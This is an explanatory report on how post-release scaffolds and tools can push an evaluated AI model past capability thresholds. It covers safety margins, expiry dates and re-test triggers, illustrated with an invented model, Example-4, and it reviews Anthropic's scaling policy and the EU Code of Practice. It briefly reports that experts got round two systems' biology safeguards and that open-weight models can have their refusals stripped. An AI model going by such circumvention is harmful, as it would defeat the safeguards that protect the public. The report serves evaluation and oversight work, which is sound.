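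The 26-point gain came from changing the model, so only the 8-point gain measures what outsiders added to an unchanged one. The difference suggests that assessors learn little about the product people will use by testing a raw model, and that outsiders found it hard to add much once OpenAI had trained the model for this kind of work. METR treats the second conclusion as tentative because it could not retrain the whole model and did not test dangerous tasks, on which OpenAI may have done less work and left more room for improvement. The 26-point gain may be an overestimate, because METR had spent only a day or two on the raw model.

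Two outside scaffolds, an August 2023 version of Auto-GPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting), scored noticeably lower than METR's basic agent. An assessor who tested one popular scaffold and saw no gain could easily have missed a better one.

AISI's December 2025 trends report gives two larger estimates. The first is for SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing faults in real software. AISI compared the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best outside agent available at the time. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, a new model in a minimal scaffold had performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation of models, so assessing the older model with minimal scaffolding would have underestimated it by more than a generation.

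This comparison uses the best of many teams' entries, and the winning agents may have used far more tokens than the minimal agent. It shows what the best-equipped users could do, but not what a typical scaffold adds. By late 2025 the difference was shrinking. AISI could not tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

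The second estimate comes from AISI's own work on cyberattack tasks. Its staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for one leading model. They changed the command-line tool, added information about known attack patterns to the instructions and redesigned the agent for longer tasks. With the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold needed.

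AISI calls the tasks behind these results its development set, but also writes that its staff improved the scaffold on a separate development set. If the two sets overlapped, the gain on new tasks could be smaller than reported. The result still gives a useful idea of what a small skilled team can do in two weeks. The Example-4 record describes a similar effort by two engineers over eight working days.

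### Why later estimates disagree

Newer studies put the effect of a scaffold anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things.

The largest effects come from comparing specialised scaffolds with a general one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs many models both in one general scaffold, where the model acts by writing Python code, and in scaffolds made for particular tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the leaderboard's results on a small version of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software work and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. For o4-mini, the difference was nearly 48 points.

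Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models, including what each run cost. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that ordinary progress makes AI about 10 times cheaper to run each year at a given level of performance, so the switch would be equivalent to about two years of progress. Most of the specialised scaffolds improved accuracy, but some did so by using many more tokens.

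All these figures depend on the general scaffold used as the baseline. If it suits a test badly, any reasonable replacement will look impressive. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their own tests so closely that they would help less with real work.

In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR started from stronger scaffolds and found no clear gain from switching to commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Using Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with METR's version of ReAct. Using GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action. When METR randomly resampled its results many times, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

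METR checked whether it had put the commercial agents at a disadvantage. It rescored some correct answers that its program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks, and reran Claude Code with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, which barely changed the result. A more likely problem is that METR tested the agents unattended, while people normally work alongside them. Codex, for example, often ended its work by offering further help. An attacker who guides the agent may therefore get more from it than METR's tests suggest.

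Gundlach and colleagues saw exceptionally good results from Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. This doesn't contradict METR's findings, because Gundlach and colleagues had data on different alternative scaffolds than METR did. The gain from a new product depends on how good the original testers' scaffold was, so a team that used a weak one should expect a large correction later.

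Studies that estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds and how much from models can seem to disagree even more. In their leaderboard analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did, after adjusting for cost and differences between tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the choice of task 32%. But that study used three capable models in general coding scaffolds, so neither the models nor the scaffolds differed greatly. It also looked at individual tasks, some far harder than others, whereas the leaderboard analysis used each test's average score. The scaffold's small share of the variation therefore doesn't mean that no scaffold could make a large difference.

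A scaffold may change how many tokens or how much time a model uses even when it doesn't change the score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, likewise found modest differences between scaffolds in the quality of the work but large differences in running time. If each attempt costs half as much, an attacker on a fixed budget can make twice as many.

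The model's strength also matters, but not in a consistent direction. SkillAudit and OSWorld-MCP found that skills and screen-control tools helped weaker models more. Starace registered the same prediction for scaffolds before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research and reading files. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs that failed because of a software fault at Anthropic.

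| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Among the three Claude models, the stronger ones depended less on the scaffold for easy questions, as predicted. On harder questions, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap between scaffolds, from 56% to 84%. Some of this gap may come from the unequal tools, because the simple scaffold, which produced the low score, ran without the text editor. The gap also falls from 28 points to 14 if failed runs count as wrong answers. The results rule out a general assumption that strong models gain little from a better scaffold, but they don't support the opposite rule, since GPT-5.5 gained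 little at both difficulty levels.

A test that has become too easy hides gains. On the Level 2 questions that came with documents, Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% in the simple scaffold, so planning ahead could not have raised their scores. Testers who see no gain should check that the tasks left room for one. A one-point gain can also mean more near the maximum score. Going from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of the remaining failures, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth. Gundlach and colleagues rescaled their scores for this reason.

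Developers build some of these gains into later models. In 2023 people had to ask a model to reason step by step, whereas reasoning models now do so by default. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that current models have similarly absorbed much of the planning and navigation that earlier scaffolds supplied. A scaffold from 2024 may therefore add little to a model from 2026, but it can still add a great deal to the older model it was made for, which matters if that model is still in use. Developers can also train a model inside their own scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude does so well in Claude Code. If so, Claude Code could lose its advantage when connected to another company's model.

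The estimates vary so much that an assessor shouldn't add one study's figure to another model's score. Testers should measure the gain on the model and dangerous task they are assessing, using several scaffolds. For Example-4, these could be the original loop, a popular public agent and the start-up's scaffold that divides work among ten copies. Gundlach and colleagues recommend taking the best result when the aim is to find a system's maximum ability. The best of several scores is usually partly luck, so testers should rerun the winning scaffold on new tasks before reporting its gain.

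## Setting a safety margin and an expiry date

A test can only include tools that exist on the day. To allow for later ones, an assessor can leave a safety margin, which is the gap between the measured result and the capability threshold, or put an expiry date on the result. Both come from the same calculation. If the testers measure a level *s*, the threshold is *T*, and new tools and scaffolds add an expected *g* per month, the result lasts for about

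(*T* − *s*) / *g* months.

Someone who sets the expiry date first can calculate the margin from it. A result that has to last *L* months needs a margin of *g* × *L*.

Example-4, the invented model, solved 3 of 20 tasks against a threshold of 10, so its margin is 7 tasks. *g* is harder to estimate. As a rough guide, AISI raised a model's success rate on cyberattack tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, or about two tasks in 20, in two weeks of scaffold work. The table shows how long the result stays valid if outsiders achieve a gain of that size once a year, every four months or every month.

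| Gain of two tasks | *g* (tasks per month) | If the true level is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.17 | 42 months | 30 months | 14 months |
| Every four months | 0.5 | 14 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| Every month | 2 | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 1 month |

The level of 5 allows for successes that the checking program missed. The level of 7.6 is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 20, if the tasks are a random sample of those an attacker might face. *R-BED* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems, would use 7.6, because it accepts a claim about a rate only if the upper bound is at or below a threshold fixed before the test.

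The time starts when the test ends, which for Example-4 was March 27, 2026, and not when the model is released. At the middle rate, a level of 3 gives an expiry date in late May 2027, and a level of 5 gives one in late January 2027. The developer should also subtract the time it would need to repeat the test and strengthen its safeguards.

If the developer instead wants every result to last a year at the middle rate, it needs a margin of 6 tasks and must act once a model solves more than 4. It can also build the margin into the scoring. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the evaluation threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. The rule is cautious, but nobody can tell how many months its margin will last without an estimate of *g*.

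Companies do not always specify a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for the frequency of its evaluations, partly because its framework mentions a "safety buffer" without giving its size or explaining how it determines the timing of tests.

### When the gain comes all at once

The formula assumes that gains arrive steadily. Suppose instead that in late June 2026 the start-up releases its scaffold that divides work among ten copies of a model, and Example-4 goes from 3 solved tasks to 11. Nothing else raises the score in the 12 months after the test. The average gain over that period is 0.67 tasks per month, which would give the result a life of 10.5 months, but it actually lasts only three months.

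Even a correct long-run average can mislead. Suppose small improvements add nothing, but a tool that adds seven tasks appears once every 14 months on average. The expected gain is again 0.5 tasks per month. If the tool is equally likely to appear at any time, the chance that it appears within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/14).

| Months since the test | Chance that the result has lapsed: steady gain | Chance that the result has lapsed: one sudden gain |
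|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 19% |
| 6 | 0% | 35% |
| 10 | 0% | 51% |
| 14 | 100% | 63% |

A developer that will accept only a 10% chance of relying on a lapsed result would have to set the expiry date at about six weeks (−14 × ln 0.9 ≈ 1.5 months). So where sudden gains are possible, the developer has to decide how much of that risk to accept, as well as estimate the average.

Real progress is probably a mixture of gradual and sudden changes. Falling token prices help attackers a little each month, while the first link to a new kind of equipment may help them all at once. The forum post *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* found uneven progress in a related quantity when it compared successive Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Over one seven-month stretch, the improvement was equivalent to using almost four times as much computing for training, but over two overlapping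 or otherwise related three-month stretches there was little improvement. The post's best guess of about four times a year doesn't show this unevenness. That estimate also describes new models, so it can't serve as *g* for an old one.

An expiry date therefore works better with a condition that can end the result early. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety argument for a coding agent. The argument's main claim is valid for three months and covers one model version, one scaffold and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the developer repeats the evaluation, and until that is done the agent can propose code changes but cannot merge them. This developer controls the agent's entire configuration, but the developer of Example-4 can't freeze its customers' scaffolds, so it has to watch for the outside events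 listed in its assessment record.

### A margin of four and a gain of five

Developers can also express a margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's early safety policy used a factor of four. Gains on this scale multiply, so two successive doublings use up a fourfold margin.

A single enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 exceeds a fourfold safety margin, taking a model from a quarter of the threshold to 25% above it (5 / 4 = 1.25). On a test where scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in computing, the margin is worth about 6 points and the enhancement about 7. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, so one ordinary addition could use up the whole margin.

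This comparison is only a warning about the size of the margin, because the same enhancement can produce very different gains on different tasks. Google made Minerva by training its PaLM model further on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that standard cleaning removes. Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 67 on two hard tests and below 9 on two easier ones. When they fitted a trend to get exact values, the gain on one of the hard tests was 1,700, but they considered some of these estimates implausible. A margin in effective computing therefore can't be interpreted until someone measures the gain on the dangerous task itself.

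Gains from several enhancements do not simply multiply when combined. AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, solved 6.7% of problems in its basic form and 12.2% after its developers added six techniques one by one, though three of the six lowered the score slightly. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish as enhancements accumulate, but they found few studies that reported results for enhancements both separately and together.

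The figures also date from 2023, when many tests started from a model without tools or step-by-step reasoning. Current models often have both. The margin only needs to cover improvements beyond the configuration used to measure *s*, and if that configuration was already well equipped, these may be much smaller than 5.

### SaferAI's forecast

In March 2024 Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They did the work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, which wanted to know how dangerous a model could become after its developer released the weights or a thief stole them. The method had five steps:

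1. They listed 19 enhancements published between May 2020 and October 2023, with an estimated compute-equivalent gain for each.
2. They adjusted each gain to an imaginary average task. WebGPT, which taught a model to use a web browser, had gains above 15 and 220 on two tests of question answering. They chose 20 for question answering in general and multiplied by two-fifths because it helps less with other work, which gave 8.
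3. They combined the enhancements of each kind, shrinking the smaller gain to allow for overlap. For tools, they started with WebGPT's 8, multiplied by 2^0.2 for a system that retrieves similar text, then by 7^0.3 for Toolformer, and reached 16.
4. They combined the five kinds in the same spirit. The largest total counts in full, the next is raised to the power 0.6, the third to 0.6² and so on.
5. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the combined gain over time.

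The last totals for the five kinds were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplied together, they come to about 860 million, but the shrinking powers in the fourth step reduce that to about 45,500.

The line rose by one order of magnitude per year, so the training compute needed to match the gains from enhancements grew tenfold each year. Lifland and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.6 partly by intuition and also tried other values. The last two columns of the table below apply the expiry formula to their rates, using logarithms because the gains multiply. The table includes a margin of 30 because Davidson and colleagues gave 5 to 30 as the typical range for a single enhancement.

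| Power used in step 4 | Growth in gain per year | Life of a margin of 4 | Life of a margin of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 12 months | 30 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 9 months | 22 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 7 months | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 4.5 months | 11 months |

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously. They described many of the inputs as guesses and the average task as poorly defined. They also noted that later enhancements tend to use more computing when they run, which exaggerates the trend, and that leaving out enhancements nobody could quantify understates it. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out but had no data to check this.

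Other features of the estimate suggest that it is too high for a single model. Lifland and colleagues set a limit of 100 times the usual running cost, but two of their entries exceed it: LATS, at about 160 times, and the method in which a second model chooses among 100 answers, at 200 times. They also point out that every model has a ceiling. They doubt that any enhancement could bring GPT-2, released in 2019, up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming, and infer that GPT-2's possible gain there is below 10,000. Their formula gives a total of 45,500, more than four times that limit.

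One result, however, suggested that combining enhancements doesn't always bring diminishing returns. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, they estimated a gain of 4 for ReAct and 400 for LATS. If returns diminish, the two together should gain at most 1,600 (4 × 400), but the estimate for the combination was about 1,850. All three numbers are extrapolated from a trend with only two points, so the evidence is weak.

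Lifland and colleagues recommended experiments that would hold one model fixed, add enhancements singly and in combination, and track its scores directly instead of converting them to an equivalent amount of computing. The rate of improvement was still uncertain by 2026. Gundlach and colleagues analysed scaffolds for 18 models but had too little data over time to estimate how fast scaffolds were improving or how much further they could improve.

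For now, an assessor can estimate *g* by testing the same snapshot twice, each time with the best tools then available. If Example-4 solves 3 tasks in March and 5 in September, *g* was a third of a task per month. At that rate, the remaining margin of 5 tasks would last another 15 months. The assessor can't tell from two tests whether the gain was gradual, so they should also find out which tool produced it.

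### Why age alone is a poor guide

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, July 2026) audits how old the evidence usually is and offers a framework for deciding whether a claim is still current. Both are relevant to setting expiry dates. The paper uses "half-lives" as a metaphor and estimates no rate of decay, so it doesn't provide a single lifetime for every result, which would be simpler to apply.

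Iacono audited 40 studies that appeared between July 18, 2025 and July 17, 2026, each of which tested at least one named model. The newest model in a study was typically about nine months old when the study appeared.

| Studies | Number | Median age of the newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

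In 35 of the studies, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor. Seven studies identified the exact version of a model, and three clearly repeated some of their tests on a newer one. Even recently published papers can rely on old models. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so these figures don't describe the whole field. The much larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag in capability instead of days. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

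The framework separates a model's age from Iacono's term "claim currency", which means how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models, tools and access have changed. Besides calendar time, Iacono distinguishes generational distance (how many successors have appeared, and how large the steps were) and system distance (how much the tools, scaffold, memory and other surroundings have changed). System distance matters most when new tools are added around an unchanged model. It can stay near zero for months and then increase in a day. The audit measured only calendar time, so it doesn't estimate how fast system distance grows.

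Different claims from the same test also age at different speeds. The table applies Iacono's four categories to invented claims about Example-4.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could make it out of date | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability | It cannot break into a small office network | A better scaffold or a major new model | Retest the cases most likely to change the conclusion |
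| Behaviour of a product | It refuses to scan a stranger's network | A change to the product, its tools or its rules | Record the full configuration and retest when it changes |
| Pattern of errors | It fails because it loses passwords it has found | A notes tool, though the pattern may persist when scores improve | Retest typical failures |
| Effect on people | Staff check its code less carefully than a colleague's | Often slower changes in habits and work | Check whether the effect depends on the model's ability |

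A fifth statement, that Example-4 solved 3 of 20 tasks in March 2026 in the recorded configuration, has no expiry date. Iacono recommends phrasing results in this dated form and repeating only the tests behind claims that have become doubtful. For an important claim, researchers would choose a small set of informative cases in advance and run them on the newer system. Nobody has yet shown that such a set predicts full test results, and Iacono presents the categories as a proposal that still needs validation.

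Iacono warns that "age is not an effect size". A successor model may do no better on a test that its predecessor had nearly mastered, yet cross an important threshold elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, although it had also changed the test conditions. No fixed penalty per day would fit both cases. The expiry formula allows for this by making the effect of time depend on *g* and the margin. At 0.5 tasks per month, a model gains about 3.3 tasks in 200 days, so a result with a margin of 7 is still valid but one with a margin of 3 is out of date.

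### The argument from replacement

None of this would matter much if people stopped using a model before its assessment went out of date. The argument that they effectively do so depends on four premises:

1. **Users move on.** People switch to a stronger model soon after its release, including those who intend harm.
2. **The new model is stronger in practice.** It can do more than the old one, even when the old one has the best later tools.
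3. **Someone tests the new model.** The developer assesses it with the tools available at its release.
4. **The new model is no harder to misuse.** Its safeguards are no harder to get round than the old model's, or at least not so much harder that an attacker would prefer the old one.

If all four premises hold, an attacker has nothing to gain from the old model, and the assessment of its successor covers the worst case. The third premise is fairly likely to hold for leading models. For example, the company that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised commits to assessing a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. The other three premises are less likely to hold.

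#### Whether the new model is stronger in practice

In 2023, some AI safety researchers thought that scaffolds added little compared with training a larger model. They also thought that testers could directly measure the skills a scaffold depends on, such as correcting one's own errors, and that a company could limit its largest models to partners whose scaffolds it had tested. METR's 2024 experiment supported the first point, since OpenAI's further training had improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffold work did.

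Later results make scaffolds look more important. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, compares published scores on software repairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4 in one of those scaffolds raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 24 points. Starace cites a forecasting study in which greater elicitation effort raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33% to 62.2%. The gains from scaffolds and elicitation were about as large as the gain from the new model, but the highest of these Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores was still 11 points below Claude Opus 4's.

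An older model can outperform a newer one that lacks the same scaffold. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Lifland and colleagues list a score of 86.9% for GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold. GPT-4 alone averaged 79% over four published results, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-4 in LATS scored 94.4%, which put the newer model ahead again. The second premise usually holds if attackers can move a scaffold to the new model without losing much performance.

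Some scaffolds don't transfer well between models. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching scaffolds on GAIA helped some models and harmed others. *Mingbird* (2026), a study of scaffolds for small models that run on personal computers, cites a comparison of 66 configurations in which the ranking of leading models reversed from one scaffold to another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests, from tests of reproducing research, that this happens because a scaffold restricts which solutions a model can try, while the model determines how well it carries them out. An older model with a specialised scaffold might therefore remain the best available system for a narrow dangerous task, at least until somebody adapts the scaffold to a newer model.

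The size of the effect can also depend on the model. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software upgrades, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one scaffold and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. This supports the 2023 view for the strongest models. But today's strongest model will be one of the weaker ones in a year or two, and it may still be in use when a scaffold that suits it appears.

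Researchers also disagree about how much undiscovered ability existing models have. A forum post, *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, argues that companies start on the next model before they have fully explored the last, so testers may place a model below a threshold it has already passed. One commenter estimated that this hidden ability had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because developers now draw out more of it in training. They also guessed that spending vast sums on running a model might give it the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away. Another commenter asked whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the greatest possible effort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not match Opus 4 in the software results above, but nobody has published a similar comparison across the main dangerous tasks.

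#### Whether users move on, and whether attackers would

Companies often keep a model available long after they release a better one. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in service for more than three and a half years. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) reports running GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's public interface on October 25, 2026, seven weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Developers sometimes also send requests for a new model to an older one. Anthropic passes flagged cybersecurity requests for Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 4.8, so the older model's assessment is the relevant one for those requests.

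An attacker may also prefer an old model because its safeguards are weaker. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart and found a way to make each answer prohibited biological questions. This took an expert 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one. If a new tool makes the older system capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the newer system's extra ability may not be worth the effort of getting past its safeguards. This won't apply to every pair of models, since AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and the strength of its safeguards.

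Open-weight models are the clearest exception to the replacement argument. Their users can cheaply remove refusals and switch off any outside monitoring, and the developer can't repair or withdraw downloaded copies. These models are also close behind the best closed ones. AISI put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025, and a year later Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated about three months for the best of them. Three months is less than the 6 to 12 months that the forum commenter thought heavy spending might be worth. An open-weight model with a better scaffold and a large budget could therefore reach the same dangerous level as the leading closed models, but without their safeguards.

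The replacement argument works best for a closed model with a firm withdrawal date. If the developer will withdraw Example-4 in January 2027 and the result lasts until May, the developer may not need another test. A model that stayed available for 43 months, as GPT-4 did, would need an initial margin of more than 21 tasks at the middle rate of 0.5 tasks per month. The whole test has only 20 tasks, so the developer would have to renew the result several times. An open-weight model has no withdrawal date, so before release its developer has to judge what the model could do with tools that nobody has built yet.

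## Choosing when to test again

An expiry date sets the deadline for a new test, but a tool released a week after the old test can make the result wrong long before then. A developer can therefore also list events that require an earlier test. Both the date and the events are re-test triggers, meaning that they require someone to repeat an assessment.

### What dates and events each miss

Suppose the developer of Example-4, the invented model, tests it every six months. If an important tool is equally likely to appear on any day, the developer will rely on an outdated result for three months on average and six at worst, plus the time the new test takes. If the developer instead keeps a list of events that prompt a new test, the delay shrinks to the time somebody needs to notice the tool, judge it important and test the model with it.

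| What happens after the test | With a six-month date | With a list of events |
|---|---|---|
| A much better scaffold comes out after one month | The developer finds out five months later | The developer finds out quickly, if someone is watching |
| Ten small tools each add half a task | The next test shows the total gain | Nobody acts, because no single tool seems important |
| A criminal group builds a private tool | The next test helps only if the testers build something similar | Nobody knows about it |
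| Nothing relevant changes | The developer pays for a test it didn't need | The developer pays only for watching |

An outsider can easily check whether a company tested by a set date, but deciding whether an important event has happened takes judgement, and the person judging often works for the company that would have to pay for the test and might have to restrict its product afterwards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes a similar conflict in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the older policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to pause development. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think it made unreasonable decisions. A company deciding whether an outside tool is important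 enough to justify a new test faces the same temptation on a smaller scale.

### Anthropic's change from three months to six

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. One of the policy's testing intervals was three months of accumulated improvements in areas such as prompting and scaffolding. Anthropic extended that interval to six months in October 2024.

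Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy updates that it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". One round had finished three days late, and the delay let teams refine their elicitation. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, although Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic adds that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

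This is a reasonable trade if the extra time goes into elicitation. At the middle rate of gain assumed for Example-4, half a task per month, three more months use up 1.5 tasks of the safety margin. Two weeks of scaffold work as productive as AISI's could raise the measured score by about two tasks. A hurried test could therefore underestimate the model by more than the model would gain in the extra three months. The argument is weaker when gains come suddenly, because better elicitation in March can't show the effect of a scaffold released in June.

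Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how the six-month rule worked. Anthropic first made a preliminary check of new and existing models, as needed, to see whether any was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's effective compute, judged from automated tests in risky subjects, had risen at least fourfold.
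- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Ideally, testing and the decision that followed would take about a month.

The second condition covered outside progress, since a footnote included better prompting and agent scaffolding among the methods. Anthropic measured advances in these methods by calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The condition was therefore met after six months, however many useful scaffolds developers had released. This was the only automatic trigger for a model that Anthropic had not changed, because the model's effective compute stayed the same. But the policy compared each model with the last one fully assessed, so it was unclear whether an old model needed its own test once a stronger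 successor had passed.

In the full assessment, testers also had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements, meaning ones that a moderately resourced group could use without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. These would include a public MCP server but not an attack system that a government spent a year building. Testers also informally forecast how much elicitation might improve before the next round of testing. The first policy had used a sixfold buffer instead, but Anthropic dropped that number in 2024 because it didn't think the science could support a precise one.

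### Risk Reports since February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced these assessments with Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some it uses only internally. It describes the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about the model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The first report appeared in February, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August.

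Anthropic made the change partly because thresholds had proved hard to apply. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish. It also argued that one company acting alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards in the old policy.

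Karnofsky's further reason is that a company can describe a risk more honestly if the description doesn't automatically force it to stop work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning and welcome the reports. But they worry that the reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account, since the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

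Anthropic's earlier policy required a comprehensive assessment every six months. The new one requires a report every three to six months, with evaluations and results for every model the report covers. But it doesn't require Anthropic to have run those evaluations since the last report, so an August report could include an older model's results from February.

The information may also be older than the publication date suggests. Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so if the next report comes six months later, readers will by then be relying on information up to seven months old. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. It wants the reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each new model, and to stay applicable for several months.

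Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, in which case it has 30 days to publish. If a volunteer published a tool that made an existing Claude model better at designing weapons, neither requirement would apply, but Anthropic could still choose to test that model at once and describe the result in its next report.

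Regular reports discourage unexplained changes inside Anthropic. Karnofsky has often heard colleagues point out that if they changed a safeguard, they would have to explain it in the next update. But people outside the company can publish new tools without explaining anything to Anthropic.

Outsiders may soon help companies decide when to test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei also proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing. An embedded evaluator could object when a company delays a test, but would still need someone to watch public registries for new tools.

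### The European rule on new tools

The European Union has the most explicit rule about tools. Its *Code of Practice* (2025) explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Independent experts led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drafted that chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

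Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these companies. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The last column of the Example-4 record is a list of this kind, giving events that would contradict each assumption.

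The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or "affordances" have changed or will change, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing when it runs.
- People use the model differently or have built it into different systems.
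- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on whether the test results apply outside the test, or testing methods have improved substantially.

"Affordances" here include access to tools, other AI models, computing power and physical systems, so both new software and a new link to a cloud laboratory could count.

The Code doesn't require the company itself to have made the change. The volunteer's network scanner could therefore require an update for Example-4 as an additional tool, a new integration, or a development that makes the old test less realistic. The company could reply that the scanner isn't important enough. "Materially" has no numerical definition, and the company makes the first judgement.

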